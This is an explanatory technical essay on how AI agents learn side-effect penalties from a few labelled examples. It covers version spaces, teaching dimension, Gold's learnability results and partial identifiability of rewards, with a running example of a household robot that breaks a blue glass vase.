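# Non-identifiability of the property that a few penalized examples are meant to pick out

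## Side-effect penalties learned from disapproved outcomes

An AI system that learns what to avoid from a few disapproved outcomes usually cannot tell from those outcomes alone which rule the supervisor had in mind, because several rules fit them. Suppose a supervisor penalizes a household robot for breaking a blue glass vase. The supervisor may object to broken glass, to broken vases or to the robot handling blue things, and the robot's later behaviour depends on which of these it infers. This problem arises in research on side effects, the damage that a system does to its surroundings while it carries out its task.

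A side effect is a change that an agent (any system that chooses actions, such as a robot or a game-playing program) makes to its surroundings and that its task did not require. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. An objective that scores only one aspect of a large environment gives every other aspect zero value, so even a tiny gain on the task justifies a large disruption elsewhere. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every such disruption in advance.

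*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains the difficulty by dividing the reward into two parts. One part covers the task, which designers specify roughly correctly because they built the agent to do it. The other covers how the agent should treat its environment regardless of the task, and it has to account for everything else that can happen. Robotics still has this difficulty, because conditions that nobody measures stay unprotected. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, contrasts the distance between two objects, which a program can compute from their positions, with cleanliness, which requires other evidence.

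### States, rewards and the penalty term

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether it is pushing a box and what lies on the floor. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. A *reward function* assigns a number to each transition, and the agent looks for the behavior that earns the highest total. *Features* are the separate properties that describe a state, such as "pushing a box" or "type of floor". The agent treats two situations with the same value on every feature as the same state.

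A penalty function assigns a cost to outcomes, and the agent's designers subtract it from the reward for the task:

R(s, a, s′) = R_task(s, a, s′) − β · P(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, P the penalty function and β the weight on the penalty. Suppose the robot loses one point per step, the direct route to the kitchen takes 12 steps and breaks a vase, and the route around the vase takes 16. With no penalty, the robot takes the direct route. With a penalty of 10 for breaking the vase and β = 1, the robot would lose 22 points on the direct route, so it goes around. With β = 0.3, it would lose only 15 points on the direct route, so it goes that way and breaks the vase.

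The penalty weight also separates side effects from damage that the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared breaking the vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, while the few steps saved by walking through the vase do not.

The right penalty weight can be hard to find. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in fixed steps may jump directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. A penalty on its own also naturally leads to inaction. In the training runs of *RLVP* (2026), a penalty without a reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every repetition.

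### Penalties designed without labels

Some researchers have tried to write P once, in a form general enough for any environment, so that nobody has to label anything. Krakovna and colleagues built theirs from a baseline, meaning the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing at its last step, and a measure of how far the actual state departs from it. Their measure, relative reachability, is

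d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

where s_t is the actual state, s′_t the baseline, |S| the number of possible states, and R(x; y) a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more easily the agent can get from x to y. (This R is unrelated to the reward.) The formula averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach. A broken vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is high, and a hundred broken vases cost more than one. The choice of baseline matters as well. When the designers compared the present with the starting state instead, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant moved a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible.

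A related design, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), gives the agent a bonus for still being able to reach other goals in the same environment after its present task ends. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses part of the bonus. These hypothetical goals are drawn with equal probability from all possible states, whether or not anyone would want them.

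The main weakness of designed penalties is that they ignore what people want. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release harmless oxygen and others release poison, so a small amount of poison incurs a lower penalty than a large amount of oxygen. No choice of weight fixes this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste. Information about which changes are bad has to come from something other than their size.

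*Worrying about the Vase*, published in 2018 by the pseudonymous researcher TurnTrout, proposed that a supervisor show the agent some acceptable changes and that the agent pay a penalty for every change to an object that is not on the list. According to the proposal, an incomplete list should make the agent miss opportunities but not cause damage. In simulated grid worlds with a reasonable level of sensor noise, the agent with the list reached its goals without any side effects, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. However, the method depends on how the agent categorizes objects. If the agent starts seeing a tile floor as many separate tiles, it may no longer count the removal of a tile as a change to the floor.

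### A penalty learned from approval and disapproval

A supervisor can also label bad outcomes, and the agent can learn a penalty function from the labels. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) developed such a method for agents that start with no knowledge of their side effects. Their main example is a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box as fast as it can, because its model of the room includes everything relevant to speed but nothing about rugs. They limited the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, appear immediately after an action, and do not prevent the agent from finishing its task.

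The method has three steps.

1. **Labels.** The agent picks pairs of a state and an action at random and asks the human to approve or disapprove each one. An approved pair gets a penalty of 0 and a disapproved pair a fixed penalty k, which the experimenters set to the largest penalty in the problem. A strict supervisor disapproves every side effect and a lenient one only the severe ones.
2. **Prediction.** A random forest learns to predict the penalty from the features of the pair. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions about their features, and its prediction is the average over the trees. It extends the labels to pairs that nobody has labelled.
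3. **Planning.** The agent plans again with the predicted penalty as a second objective. The task comes first. A number called the slack fixes how much task reward the agent may give up, and within that allowance the agent chooses the behaviour with the lowest predicted penalty.

In the kitchen example, the route around the vase takes four extra steps, so the robot needs a slack of at least four. Saisubramanian and colleagues compute this minimum by solving the task twice, once with all actions allowed and once with every harmful action disabled, and taking the difference. They prefer slack to a weighted sum partly because the two objectives may have different units, such as minutes spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug.

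The experiments used simulated grids of 15 by 15 squares. In the box-pushing task, some floor surfaces carried a penalty of 10 and others a penalty of 5. In a driving task, the car splashed water when it crossed a puddle at high speed, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was near and 5 otherwise. With 500 labelled pairs, strict approval considerably reduced the penalties incurred in settings where the agent could avoid the side effects. Lenient approval did worse because it gave no information about the mild ones. When some harm was unavoidable, the agent trained with strict approval could not pick the lesser harm, because every disapproved action carried the same penalty k.

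A label of this kind is a single yes or no about a whole event and does not identify which feature the human minded, so what the forest learns depends heavily on the features it is given. Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the box-pushing robot's description of its state, which left only whether it was pushing the box. Pushing over the rug and pushing over bare floor then looked identical, so the human's approval of one conflicted with the disapproval of the other, and the agent became worse at avoiding the damage. The same thing happened to the car when its description recorded speed but not puddles or pedestrians.

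A short, well-chosen list of features can also help identify the penalized property, though this is less noticed. In the successful box-pushing runs, the state also contained the robot's coordinates, but the experimenters trained the forest only on the pushing and the surface, so it could not attribute the penalty to the robot's location. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), which adds the learned penalty to the task reward with fixed weights, also limits the features in a vase environment. Its model uses two features, whether a vase is present and whether the floor is carpeted, and only three combinations of these can occur. Because the model has no feature for colour or material, it cannot attribute a disapproved breakage to either, so the designers had settled most of the question before collecting any labels.

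Robots that work from camera images have no such short list, so they depend more on the examples. *Position* (2026), which concerns reward models for robot arms, reports that training on videos of failures with penalties marked moment by moment improved accuracy by about 10 percent even on the hardest tasks, tool use and pouring liquid. But good predictions on familiar objects don't show how the model will treat new ones. *GIFT* (2026) describes a reward function learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush, which may assign arbitrary values to scenes that contain molding clay, even if the clay plays the same part in the task.

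### The blue glass vase

Suppose a supervisor has penalized a household robot three times, each time for breaking a blue glass vase. In every event the robot touches one object and records four yes-or-no attributes: whether the object is glass, whether it is a vase, whether it is blue, and whether it broke. All three penalized examples are "yes" on all four attributes, so the second and third don't rule out any candidate for the penalized property that was consistent with the first.

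A candidate property is a feature, or combination of features, that all the penalized examples share and that the supervisor might object to. Three natural candidates are breaking glass, breaking vases and touching blue objects, though many more fit. The table applies these three to past events and to three events that have not happened yet.

| Event | Glass | Vase | Blue | Broken | "Breaking glass" | "Breaking vases" | "Touching blue objects" |
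|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue glass vase, broken (three times) | yes | yes | yes | yes | penalty | penalty | penalty |
| Clear drinking glass, broken | yes | no | no | yes | penalty | none | none |
| Brown clay vase, broken | no | yes | no | yes | none | penalty | none |
| Blue plastic cup, touched | no | no | yes | no | none | none | penalty |

The candidates agree about everything the supervisor has labelled and part ways on each of the new events. An outcome on which two candidates disagree is a *distinguishing example*, since its label would rule one of them out. Here a single label on the drinking glass would tell the robot whether "breaking glass" survives, but would not separate the other two. (More labels do not always help: formal work on reward learning shows that some kinds of data leave several reward functions standing however much of it there is.)

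A random forest illustrates how a learner can generalize in this robot's case when no such label arrives. Trained on only the three breakages, the forest predicts the full penalty for every event, including a light touch on a wooden chair, because all its examples have the same penalty. Suppose the supervisor then approves that touch. The chair is not glass, not a vase, not blue and not broken, so any one of these four attributes perfectly separates the approved case from the penalized ones. If a quarter of the trees split on each attribute and the full penalty is 10, the forest predicts a penalty of 5 for a broken drinking glass or a broken clay vase, since each shares two attributes with the penalized cases. It predicts 2.5 for touching a blue cup, which shares only one.

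If each of these objects stands in turn on the direct route to the kitchen and a detour takes four extra steps, a robot that minimizes the sum of the predicted penalty and the penalty for its steps goes around the drinking glass and the clay vase but brushes past the cup. For a supervisor who minds broken glass, only the detour around the vase is needless, but for one who minds the robot touching blue things, all three choices are wrong.

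## The set of penalties that fit the examples

The random forest in the vase example learned one of many penalty functions that agree with the supervisor's labels. The alternatives are easy to count if each function gives an event either a fixed penalty or none, and the robot describes events only by the four attributes glass, vase, blue and broken.

The *consistent set* contains all the penalty functions, among those the learner can consider, that agree with every label so far. In symbols,

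C(H, D) = { P in H : P(x) = y for every pair (x, y) in D }

Here H is the *hypothesis class*, meaning all the penalty functions the learner can consider, and D is the list of labels. Each label pairs an event x with a value y, which is 1 if the supervisor disapproved of the event and 0 if they approved. A learner can find the set by listing every penalty in H and removing those that get any label wrong. Machine-learning researchers usually call the result the *version space*. Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) presented a method for finding all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

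The definition assumes that the labels contain no mistakes. If the supervisor penalizes one breakage and approves an identical one, no penalty function agrees with both labels, so the consistent set is empty.

### How many penalties fit one broken vase

Four yes-or-no attributes give 2^4 = 16 kinds of event. A penalty function assigns a yes or a no to each kind, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible functions. The label on the broken blue glass vase fixes one of the 16 answers and leaves 32,768 functions, and repeating that label rules out no more. Labels on k different kinds leave 2^(16−k) functions, so labels on ten different kinds would still leave 64.

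Most of these penalties are odd. One of them forbids broken blue glass vases and intact wooden chairs and allows everything else. A designer can exclude such rules by restricting the class to *conjunctions*, which are rules that require one or more attributes at once. "Breaking glass" requires glass and broken, and "touching blue objects" requires only blue. Four attributes allow 16 conjunctions, counting the one with no requirements, which penalizes every event. The conjunction that requires all four attributes penalizes only broken blue glass vases.

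The broken blue glass vase has all four attributes, so it satisfies all 16 conjunctions. Restricting the candidates to these conjunctions reduced their number from 65,536 to 16, and the supervisor's label eliminates none of the 16. A larger class also includes rules that require an attribute to be absent, such as "breaking glass that is not blue". Each attribute can then be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^4 = 81 rules. The label eliminates 65 of them and leaves the same 16.

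With labels of both kinds, the set of consistent rules can shrink quickly. Mitchell's lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning* use the example of someone who enjoys water sports only on some days. Six attributes describe the weather and the water, and the learner considers only conjunctions of conditions on them. After three good days and one bad one, six rules still fit. The narrowest requires sun, warmth and strong wind, while the two broadest require only sun or only warmth. All six agree about a sunny, warm, windy day with normal humidity, cool water and a changing forecast, so the learner can classify that day with confidence even though it has not seen that combination. For a sunny, warm day with light wind, three rules classify the day as good and three as bad.

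The vase robot's 16 rules do not agree in this way. One penalizes everything and another penalizes only broken blue glass vases, so these two disagree about every kind of event except the one the supervisor has already labelled.

### Labels that decide between conjunctions

The value of a distinguishing example depends on how evenly it divides the consistent set. An event with k of the four attributes satisfies 2^k of the 16 conjunctive rules. A broken clear drinking glass has two of the attributes, so 4 rules penalize it. If the supervisor disapproves of it, only those 4 remain, and if the supervisor approves, the other 12 do. Touching a blue plastic cup satisfies only 2 rules, so asking about it will most likely leave 14.

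An event that lacks exactly one attribute satisfies 8 of the 16 rules, so either label rules out half the set. Four such events, each lacking a different attribute, are enough to identify the rule. The table shows the labels from a supervisor who objects to broken glass.

| Event | Missing attribute | Label | What the robot learns | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue clay vase, broken | glass | approved | the rule requires glass | 8 |
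| Blue glass bowl, broken | vase | disapproved | vases don't matter | 4 |
| Clear glass vase, broken | blue | disapproved | colour doesn't matter | 2 |
| Blue glass vase, touched but intact | broken | approved | the rule requires breakage | 1 |

The robot can ask about the same four events whatever the supervisor objects to, and only one conjunction will fit the answers. This design needs n + 1 labels for n attributes, counting the first penalized example. With 30 attributes, that is 31 labels, although there are more than a billion kinds of event.

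*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies how few labelled examples a helpful teacher who knows the rule needs to single it out. A *teaching sequence* for a rule is a list of labelled examples that no other rule in the class fits. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the rule that needs the most examples. The examples must work for any learner that chooses a rule that fits the labels, so the teacher and learner can't rely on a code agreed beforehand.

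For conjunctions whose attributes may be required or forbidden, Goldman and Kearns proved that a rule using r of the n attributes takes r + 2 labels, or n + 1 if that is smaller. With four attributes, the hardest rule therefore takes five labels, the same number as the design in the table. "Breaking glass" takes only four. A teacher can first show two disapproved events, the broken blue glass vase and a broken clear drinking glass. The drinking glass is neither a vase nor blue, so the rule can't require either attribute. Two approved events, the broken clay vase and the intact glass one, then establish that the rule requires both glass and breakage.

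The robot doesn't know the rule, so it cannot know in advance that the drinking glass is the better question. Goldman and Kearns point out that a learner who chooses its own questions always needs at least as many labels as the teaching dimension, and may need many more. If the supervisor minds only broken blue glass vases and the robot starts with no examples, it might ask about 15 kinds of event that the supervisor approves before it asks about the one the supervisor penalizes. The robot avoids this search when it starts with a penalized example, because the four follow-up questions are all small variations on that example.

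If the penalty can be arbitrary, the supervisor must label all 16 kinds of event, because two penalties that differ only on an unlabeled kind would both fit the examples. A theorem of Goldman and Kearns gives the same number as an upper bound. It applies to any class of rules in which the events where two rules disagree always form another rule of the class. Such a class with N rules has a teaching sequence of at most ⌊log₂(N − 1)⌋ + 1 labels, which is 16 when N is 65,536.

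Many plausible penalties lie between these two cases. A supervisor may mind two things, such as broken glass and the robot touching anything blue. Goldman and Kearns show that for rules made of k conjunctions joined by "or", with ℓ required attributes in total and none forbidden, ℓ + k labels are enough. Here that makes five:

- disapproval of a broken clear drinking glass;
- approval of touching the same glass without breaking it;
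- approval of breaking a brown clay plate;
- disapproval of touching a blue plastic cup;
- approval of touching a wooden chair.

However, the learner has to know that there are at most two conjunctions. A teacher can prove that another conjunction exists by giving an example of it, but no small set of examples can rule out a third.

Numerical attributes work similarly if the class is simple enough. Suppose the supervisor objects when the robot's speed and the weight of its load both fall within certain ranges. On a grid of speeds and weights, the penalized region is a rectangle. Goldman and Kearns teach it with two disapproved points at opposite corners and four approved points just outside the edges, however fine the grid. In d dimensions, their method takes 2 + 2d points.

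A small class of rules can need as many labels as a much larger one. Goldman and Kearns describe a class with one rule that penalizes every event and, for each kind of event, a rule that penalizes everything except that kind. With 16 kinds of event, this class has only 17 rules. But to teach the rule that penalizes everything, the supervisor must label all 16 kinds, because each label rules out just one exception. The class of all 65,536 possible penalties also needs 16 labels. If the designer removes the rule that penalizes everything from the 17-rule class, a single label is enough to teach any of the others, since only one remaining rule approves each kind of event.

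Finding the shortest list of examples that eliminates every wrong rule can be hard. Goldman and Kearns show that this is equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the wrong rules, and each event covers the rules that its label would eliminate. The problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the shortest list. But repeatedly picking the event that eliminates the most remaining rules gives a list within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

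### Why a learner needs restrictions

A learner that considers all 65,536 penalties cannot generalize at all. For any kind of event without a label, each penalty in the consistent set that forbids the event can be paired with another in the set that allows it and is otherwise identical, so exactly half the set forbids it. This is true whether the learner has received one label or 15.

Mitchell's slides call this the unbiased learner and use it to argue that learning from examples requires an *inductive bias*. They define the bias of a learner as the smallest set of assumptions that would make its conclusions follow logically from the labels. Applied to the broken vase, the definition separates three learners:

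- A learner that only memorizes its labels has no bias, and it has no opinion on the drinking glass.
- A learner that keeps all consistent conjunctions, and answers only when they agree, assumes that the supervisor's rule is a conjunction. It has no opinion on the drinking glass yet, but it will have one after a few more labels.
- A learner that always adopts the narrowest consistent conjunction assumes in addition that the supervisor accepts everything the labels don't force it to penalize. It decides that breaking the drinking glass is fine.

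The choice of attributes is also part of the bias. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases* gives the example of a learner that can perceive the size, colour and shape of blocks and has to find out which ones stand stably on a table. If shape alone determines stability, a learner that uses only shape has fewer hypotheses to rule out. In the vase model described earlier, the three possible combinations of vase and carpet allow only eight yes-or-no penalties, and labelling all three combinations identifies the penalty.

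David Wolpert proved a family of results known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. His 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* shows, loosely speaking, that for any two learning methods, each makes fewer errors than the other on unseen cases under equally many possible truths. This holds even if one method picks the rule that did best on held-out data and the other picks the rule that did worst.

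Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Once six kinds have labels, the other two can be labelled in four ways. Any pair of predictions for those two is right about both in one of the four, about one in two, and about neither in one. Averaged over the four, every method has an error of one half on the unlabelled kinds, the same as guessing.

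But this average treats all four combinations as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to that assumption. If every complete assignment of labels has the same probability, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. The assumption amounts to saying that learning is impossible, so it is not a reason to think all methods are equally good. *Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, makes the similar point that learning works because not all functions are equally likely.

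Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a weaker claim survives, namely that no method that works from data alone succeeds everywhere, so each one has some bias. They suggest treating a learning method as something that takes two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and judging it by how well it does relative to that class. This view seems more useful for a robot with a handful of penalties. The designer has to justify the choice of class, and the learner's ranking of the rules within it, on grounds other than the labels.

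A restricted class can also exclude the true rule. Suppose the supervisor objects both to broken glass and to the robot touching blue things, but the robot considers only conjunctions. It asks the four questions in the table. The broken clay vase and the intact vase are blue, and the bowl and the clear vase are broken glass, so the supervisor disapproves of all four. The robot infers that no attribute is necessary and that it must avoid everything, which fits all five labels. It would discover that the true rule is outside the class only if the supervisor approved of something else, such as touching a wooden chair, because then no conjunction would fit all the labels.

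### Penalties without approvals

Supervisors often give feedback only when something goes wrong. Suppose a supervisor who objects to broken glass gives only penalties, never approval. A penalty for a broken drinking glass shows that the object need not be a vase or blue. But every penalized event will involve breaking glass, so four conjunctions will always fit: breaking glass, breaking anything, touching glass and touching anything. Further penalties cannot distinguish between them. In general, if a rule requires r attributes, 2^r conjunctions remain even after every possible penalty.

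Penalties can eliminate rules that are too narrow but not rules that are too broad, because a broader rule forbids everything the true rule forbids. For example, "avoid everything" fits any list of penalties, but a robot that follows it never does its job.

Children face a similar problem when they learn words. A child who hears a new word while a rabbit runs past could take it to mean the rabbit, its fur or its running. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) models an ideal learner who keeps only the meanings that were possible every time the word came up. This learner can identify the word's meaning in finite time even if infinitely many meanings are possible on each occasion, as long as some are more plausible than others, though the ranking can be very weak. The model requires each wrong meaning to be absent on some of the occasions when the word is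 used.

For penalties, the same method removes irrelevant attributes quickly if the examples vary. Suppose a robot records 1,000 irrelevant attributes, and each is present in a random half of the penalized events. After 17 penalties, the chance that at least one of them was present every time is below 1 percent. Three penalties for breaking identical vases would remove none of the vases' irrelevant attributes, because the same ones are present each time.

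Broader rules do not meet the requirement about absence. Whenever glass breaks, something breaks, so "breaking anything" is never absent from a penalized event. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same difficulty about words. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts, so pointing cannot distinguish the two. Blythe and colleagues accept that their learner cannot eliminate such a meaning and would have to treat it as less plausible from the start. A related ambiguity in reward learning, covered in the next section, also survives unlimited data.

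In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied how a learner could work out a language from its sentences. In the equivalent problem for penalties, a learner sees one forbidden outcome after another, guesses the rule after each, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right rule for good. Gold's proof implies that no learner can always succeed if the possible rules include every finite list of forbidden outcomes and at least one rule that forbids infinitely many.

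In the proof, a teacher repeatedly shows the learner a few penalized outcomes until the learner guesses that exactly those are forbidden. The learner must eventually guess this, because the finite list might be the true rule. The teacher then adds one new outcome and repeats the enlarged list until the learner guesses that list. If this continues so that every outcome the infinite rule forbids eventually appears, the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on the infinite rule. A learner that guesses the infinite rule early avoids this, but it fails when the true rule is finite, because no further penalty will contradict its guess.

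The difficulty largely disappears if the learner also sees approved outcomes. It can then go through a list of possible rules in a fixed order and keep the first one that fits, because a label will eventually contradict any wrong rule, whether it is too broad or too narrow.

Johnson (2004) describes an argument from Gold's theorem that children must have an innate ability that keeps them from adopting too broad a language, because they supposedly get little correction of their grammar. He also notes that scholars disagree about what exactly the theorem shows.

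Despite the theorem, some smaller classes of rules can be learned from penalties. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which ones. Roughly, each rule needs a finite set of its own examples, called a telltale, such that no narrower rule in the class also covers them all. Conjunctions meet this condition. For example, the telltale for "breaking glass" is a single broken drinking glass that is neither blue nor a vase. A learner that always adopts the narrowest fitting conjunction will therefore reach the right rule from penalties alone, provided the supervisor eventually penalizes every kind of event the rule covers.

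This guarantee is weak for a robot, which starts with a rule that is too permissive and does damage until the penalties correct it. Even after the robot reaches the right rule, it never finds out that it has, because the four rules about glass and breakage still fit the examples.

The proposal described earlier, to give an agent a list of acceptable changes, has the opposite problem because it relies on approvals alone. Approvals can show that a penalty is too broad but not that it is too narrow, so "penalize nothing" fits any list of them. The agent avoids that conclusion by assuming the broadest penalty that fits.

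### When silence counts as approval

A robot could try to use the many events that drew no comment. Researchers call this *positive-unlabelled learning*, because the learner has some examples of the thing it is looking for and a large pile that might or might not contain more. It needs an assumption about how the labels came about. The usual one is that the supervisor penalizes each objectionable event with the same probability c, whatever its attributes, so that

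Pr(penalized | event) = c · Pr(objectionable | event)

Suppose the robot's log contains 100 broken blue glass vases and 20 broken clay pots, and the supervisor penalized 20 of the vases and none of the pots. The vases suggest that c is about 0.2. If the supervisor also minded broken clay, the chance of no penalties for the 20 pots would be 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. The lack of penalties is therefore good evidence that the supervisor doesn't mind broken clay.

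The calculation fails if the assumption is false. If the vases stand in the living room and the pots in the garden, where the supervisor rarely goes, the supervisor's silence about pots is almost no evidence of whether they mind broken ones. The 20 percent rate is also ambiguous if the supervisor's objections depend on something the robot doesn't record. The labels are the same whether the supervisor minds every broken vase and comments on a fifth of them, or minds only a fifth and comments each time.

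Explicit approvals avoid these assumptions, but some eliminate many more candidate rules than others. In the vase example, approving a touch on a wooden chair eliminates only one conjunction, "avoid everything". Approving a touch on an intact blue glass vase eliminates eight, because it contradicts every conjunction that doesn't require breakage. The most useful approvals are of events that differ only slightly from a penalized one.

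### Models that choose which examples to label

All these designs assume that someone knows the candidates and can pick events that separate them. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model could find such events itself. In its example, a classifier is trained on red squares and blue circles. The training data don't determine how it should classify a blue square, so labelling one would show whether colour or shape matters.

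The method was a standard form of *active learning*, in which a model selects the examples that a person labels. The researchers trained a model on a small labelled set, ran it on a pool of unlabelled examples, and obtained labels for those where its confidence in its best answer was lowest. They added the new labels, retrained the model and repeated the process. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with examples drawn at random from the pool.

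The Waterbirds dataset has nearly the same structure as the vase problem. Its makers pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds were on the matching background, so a model could do well on it by using either the bird or the background. In the test set, only half of the birds were on the matching background.

| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Reduction in labels for the same accuracy |
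|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land bird or water bird, with misleading backgrounds | 11% | 5 times fewer |
| Treeperson | whether a photo shows a person, with buildings or trees as misleading clues | 2% | 1.6 times fewer |
| iWildCam | animal species, with new camera locations | 9% | 1.8 times fewer |
| Amazon | star rating of a review, with new reviewers | 1% | 1.3 times fewer |

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from birds on the wrong background, where average accuracy rose by 25 percent. The model had requested labels for those birds far more often than random choice would have. On Treeperson it also favoured photographs that showed the person without the usual clue or the clue without the person, although nothing in the data marked these photographs as special.

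The effect depended on pretraining, meaning earlier training on a large general dataset. Models that started from random values gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and some did worse. An image model pretrained on a smaller dataset also did no better than random choice on the wildlife photographs. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretrained models already represent features such as bird type and background separately. In support, they found that a simple linear classifier could distinguish combinations of these features much better using a pretrained model's internal representation than using an untrained model's.

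These image classifiers and this text model are much older than today's systems, so the figures matter less now than the mechanism. The mechanism has two limits when applied to penalties. First, it needs a pool that already contains distinguishing examples. One in twenty of the birds stood on the wrong background, but a robot in a household that owns only blue glass vases has no such example to ask about. Second, the model requests labels only where it is unsure. A robot that had settled firmly on "touching blue objects" would be confident about both the clay plate and the blue cup, so it would ask about neither.

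The most informative next example also depends on the learner. After the three breakages and the approved chair, the random forest from the previous section gives the broken drinking glass half the full penalty, so it would query that case. A learner that counts conjunctions has 15 conjunctions left, and only 3 of them penalize the drinking glass. It would learn more from a broken clear glass vase, which 7 of the 15 penalize.

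### Attributes nobody listed

The counts so far are based on four attributes. Suppose the designer adds a fifth, whether the object belongs to the household. There are now 32 kinds of event, more than four billion possible penalties and 32 conjunctions. If the first vase and the four objects in the table all belonged to the household, "breaking glass" and "breaking the household's glass" both fit all five labels. Labeling an event in which a borrowed glass breaks would show which of the two the designer meant, but only a designer who had thought of ownership would include that example.

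The design in the table makes this more likely because it keeps each new event as close as possible to the first. This lets each label settle one listed attribute, but it also keeps the unlisted attributes constant. Penalized examples that vary at random would eliminate many irrelevant attributes that nobody had thought of, as in the model of word learning, but they would require more labels and would eliminate only attributes that the robot records.

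If the robot doesn't record the attribute that matters, the labels may eventually conflict, as they did for the box-pushing robot that had no record of the floor surface. No penalty then fits all the examples, so the designer at least learns that something is missing.

The robot cannot tell from the labels that an attribute is missing if that attribute is the same in every labelled event. Suppose the supervisor approved breaking the clay vase because it was cheap. The robot records material, shape, colour and breakage but not value, so it finds exactly one conjunction that fits every label, "breaking glass". It will then take the direct route even if that breaks an antique clay vase.

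## What reward-learning theory says cannot be recovered from data

A robot that doesn't record an object's value would learn nothing about antiques from a thousand more labels on cheap clay vases. Researchers in *reward learning*, the inference of a reward function from people's behaviour or judgements, ask which reward functions would still fit even unlimited data of a given kind. If more than one would, the reward is only *partially identifiable* from that kind of data.

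*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what the most common kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. Its theorems concern rewards in general, so a penalty of 2 appears here as a reward of −2.

### Data as a function of the true reward

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a model with a finite list of states and actions and a fixed probability for each next state, given the present state and the action. The agent discounts the future, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its size, where γ lies between 0 and 1. A *trajectory* is an endless sequence of transitions, and a *fragment* is a finite piece of one. The *return* of either is its discounted total:

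G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that maps the true reward R* to data f(R*). For example, f can return the optimal policy for R*, or the probability, for every pair of trajectories, that the supervisor prefers one to the other. With unlimited data, a learner knows f(R*) exactly. If it fits that data perfectly, it learns some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*), but it cannot determine from the data whether R′ is the true reward.

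Each data source therefore sorts all reward functions into groups, with two functions in the same group exactly when they produce the same data. Skalse and colleagues call this sorting the *invariance partition* of f. The group that contains R* is the consistent set when the hypothesis class includes every reward function and the number of labels is unlimited.

A use of the learned reward, such as planning a route, is also a function of the reward. Call it g. The ambiguity in the data does no harm to this use if

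f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂.

Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g, meaning that every group of f lies inside a single group of g. The result is then the same whichever reward the learner picks from a group of f. This condition is a precise test of *ambiguity tolerance*.

Suppose a person always walks around the vase in the kitchen, which takes four extra steps. If she behaves optimally and we ignore discounting, the penalty for breaking the vase, measured in steps, must exceed 4, but it could be 5 or 500. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a robot in the same kitchen, because both penalties send it around the vase. In another kitchen, where the detour takes 20 extra steps, a robot with a penalty of 5 should walk straight through and a robot with a penalty of 500 should not, so the person's behavior doesn't determine what the robot should do there.

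The same relation ranks data sources by ambiguity. If f ≤ g but not g ≤ f, then f is strictly less ambiguous than g. Anything a learner could compute from f(R) alone is at least as ambiguous as f, so a better algorithm cannot recover information about R that f(R) does not contain. Some pairs of sources are incomparable because each determines something about R that the other does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone.

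### Changes to the reward that leave the data the same

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one member into another. The best known is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number and sets

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

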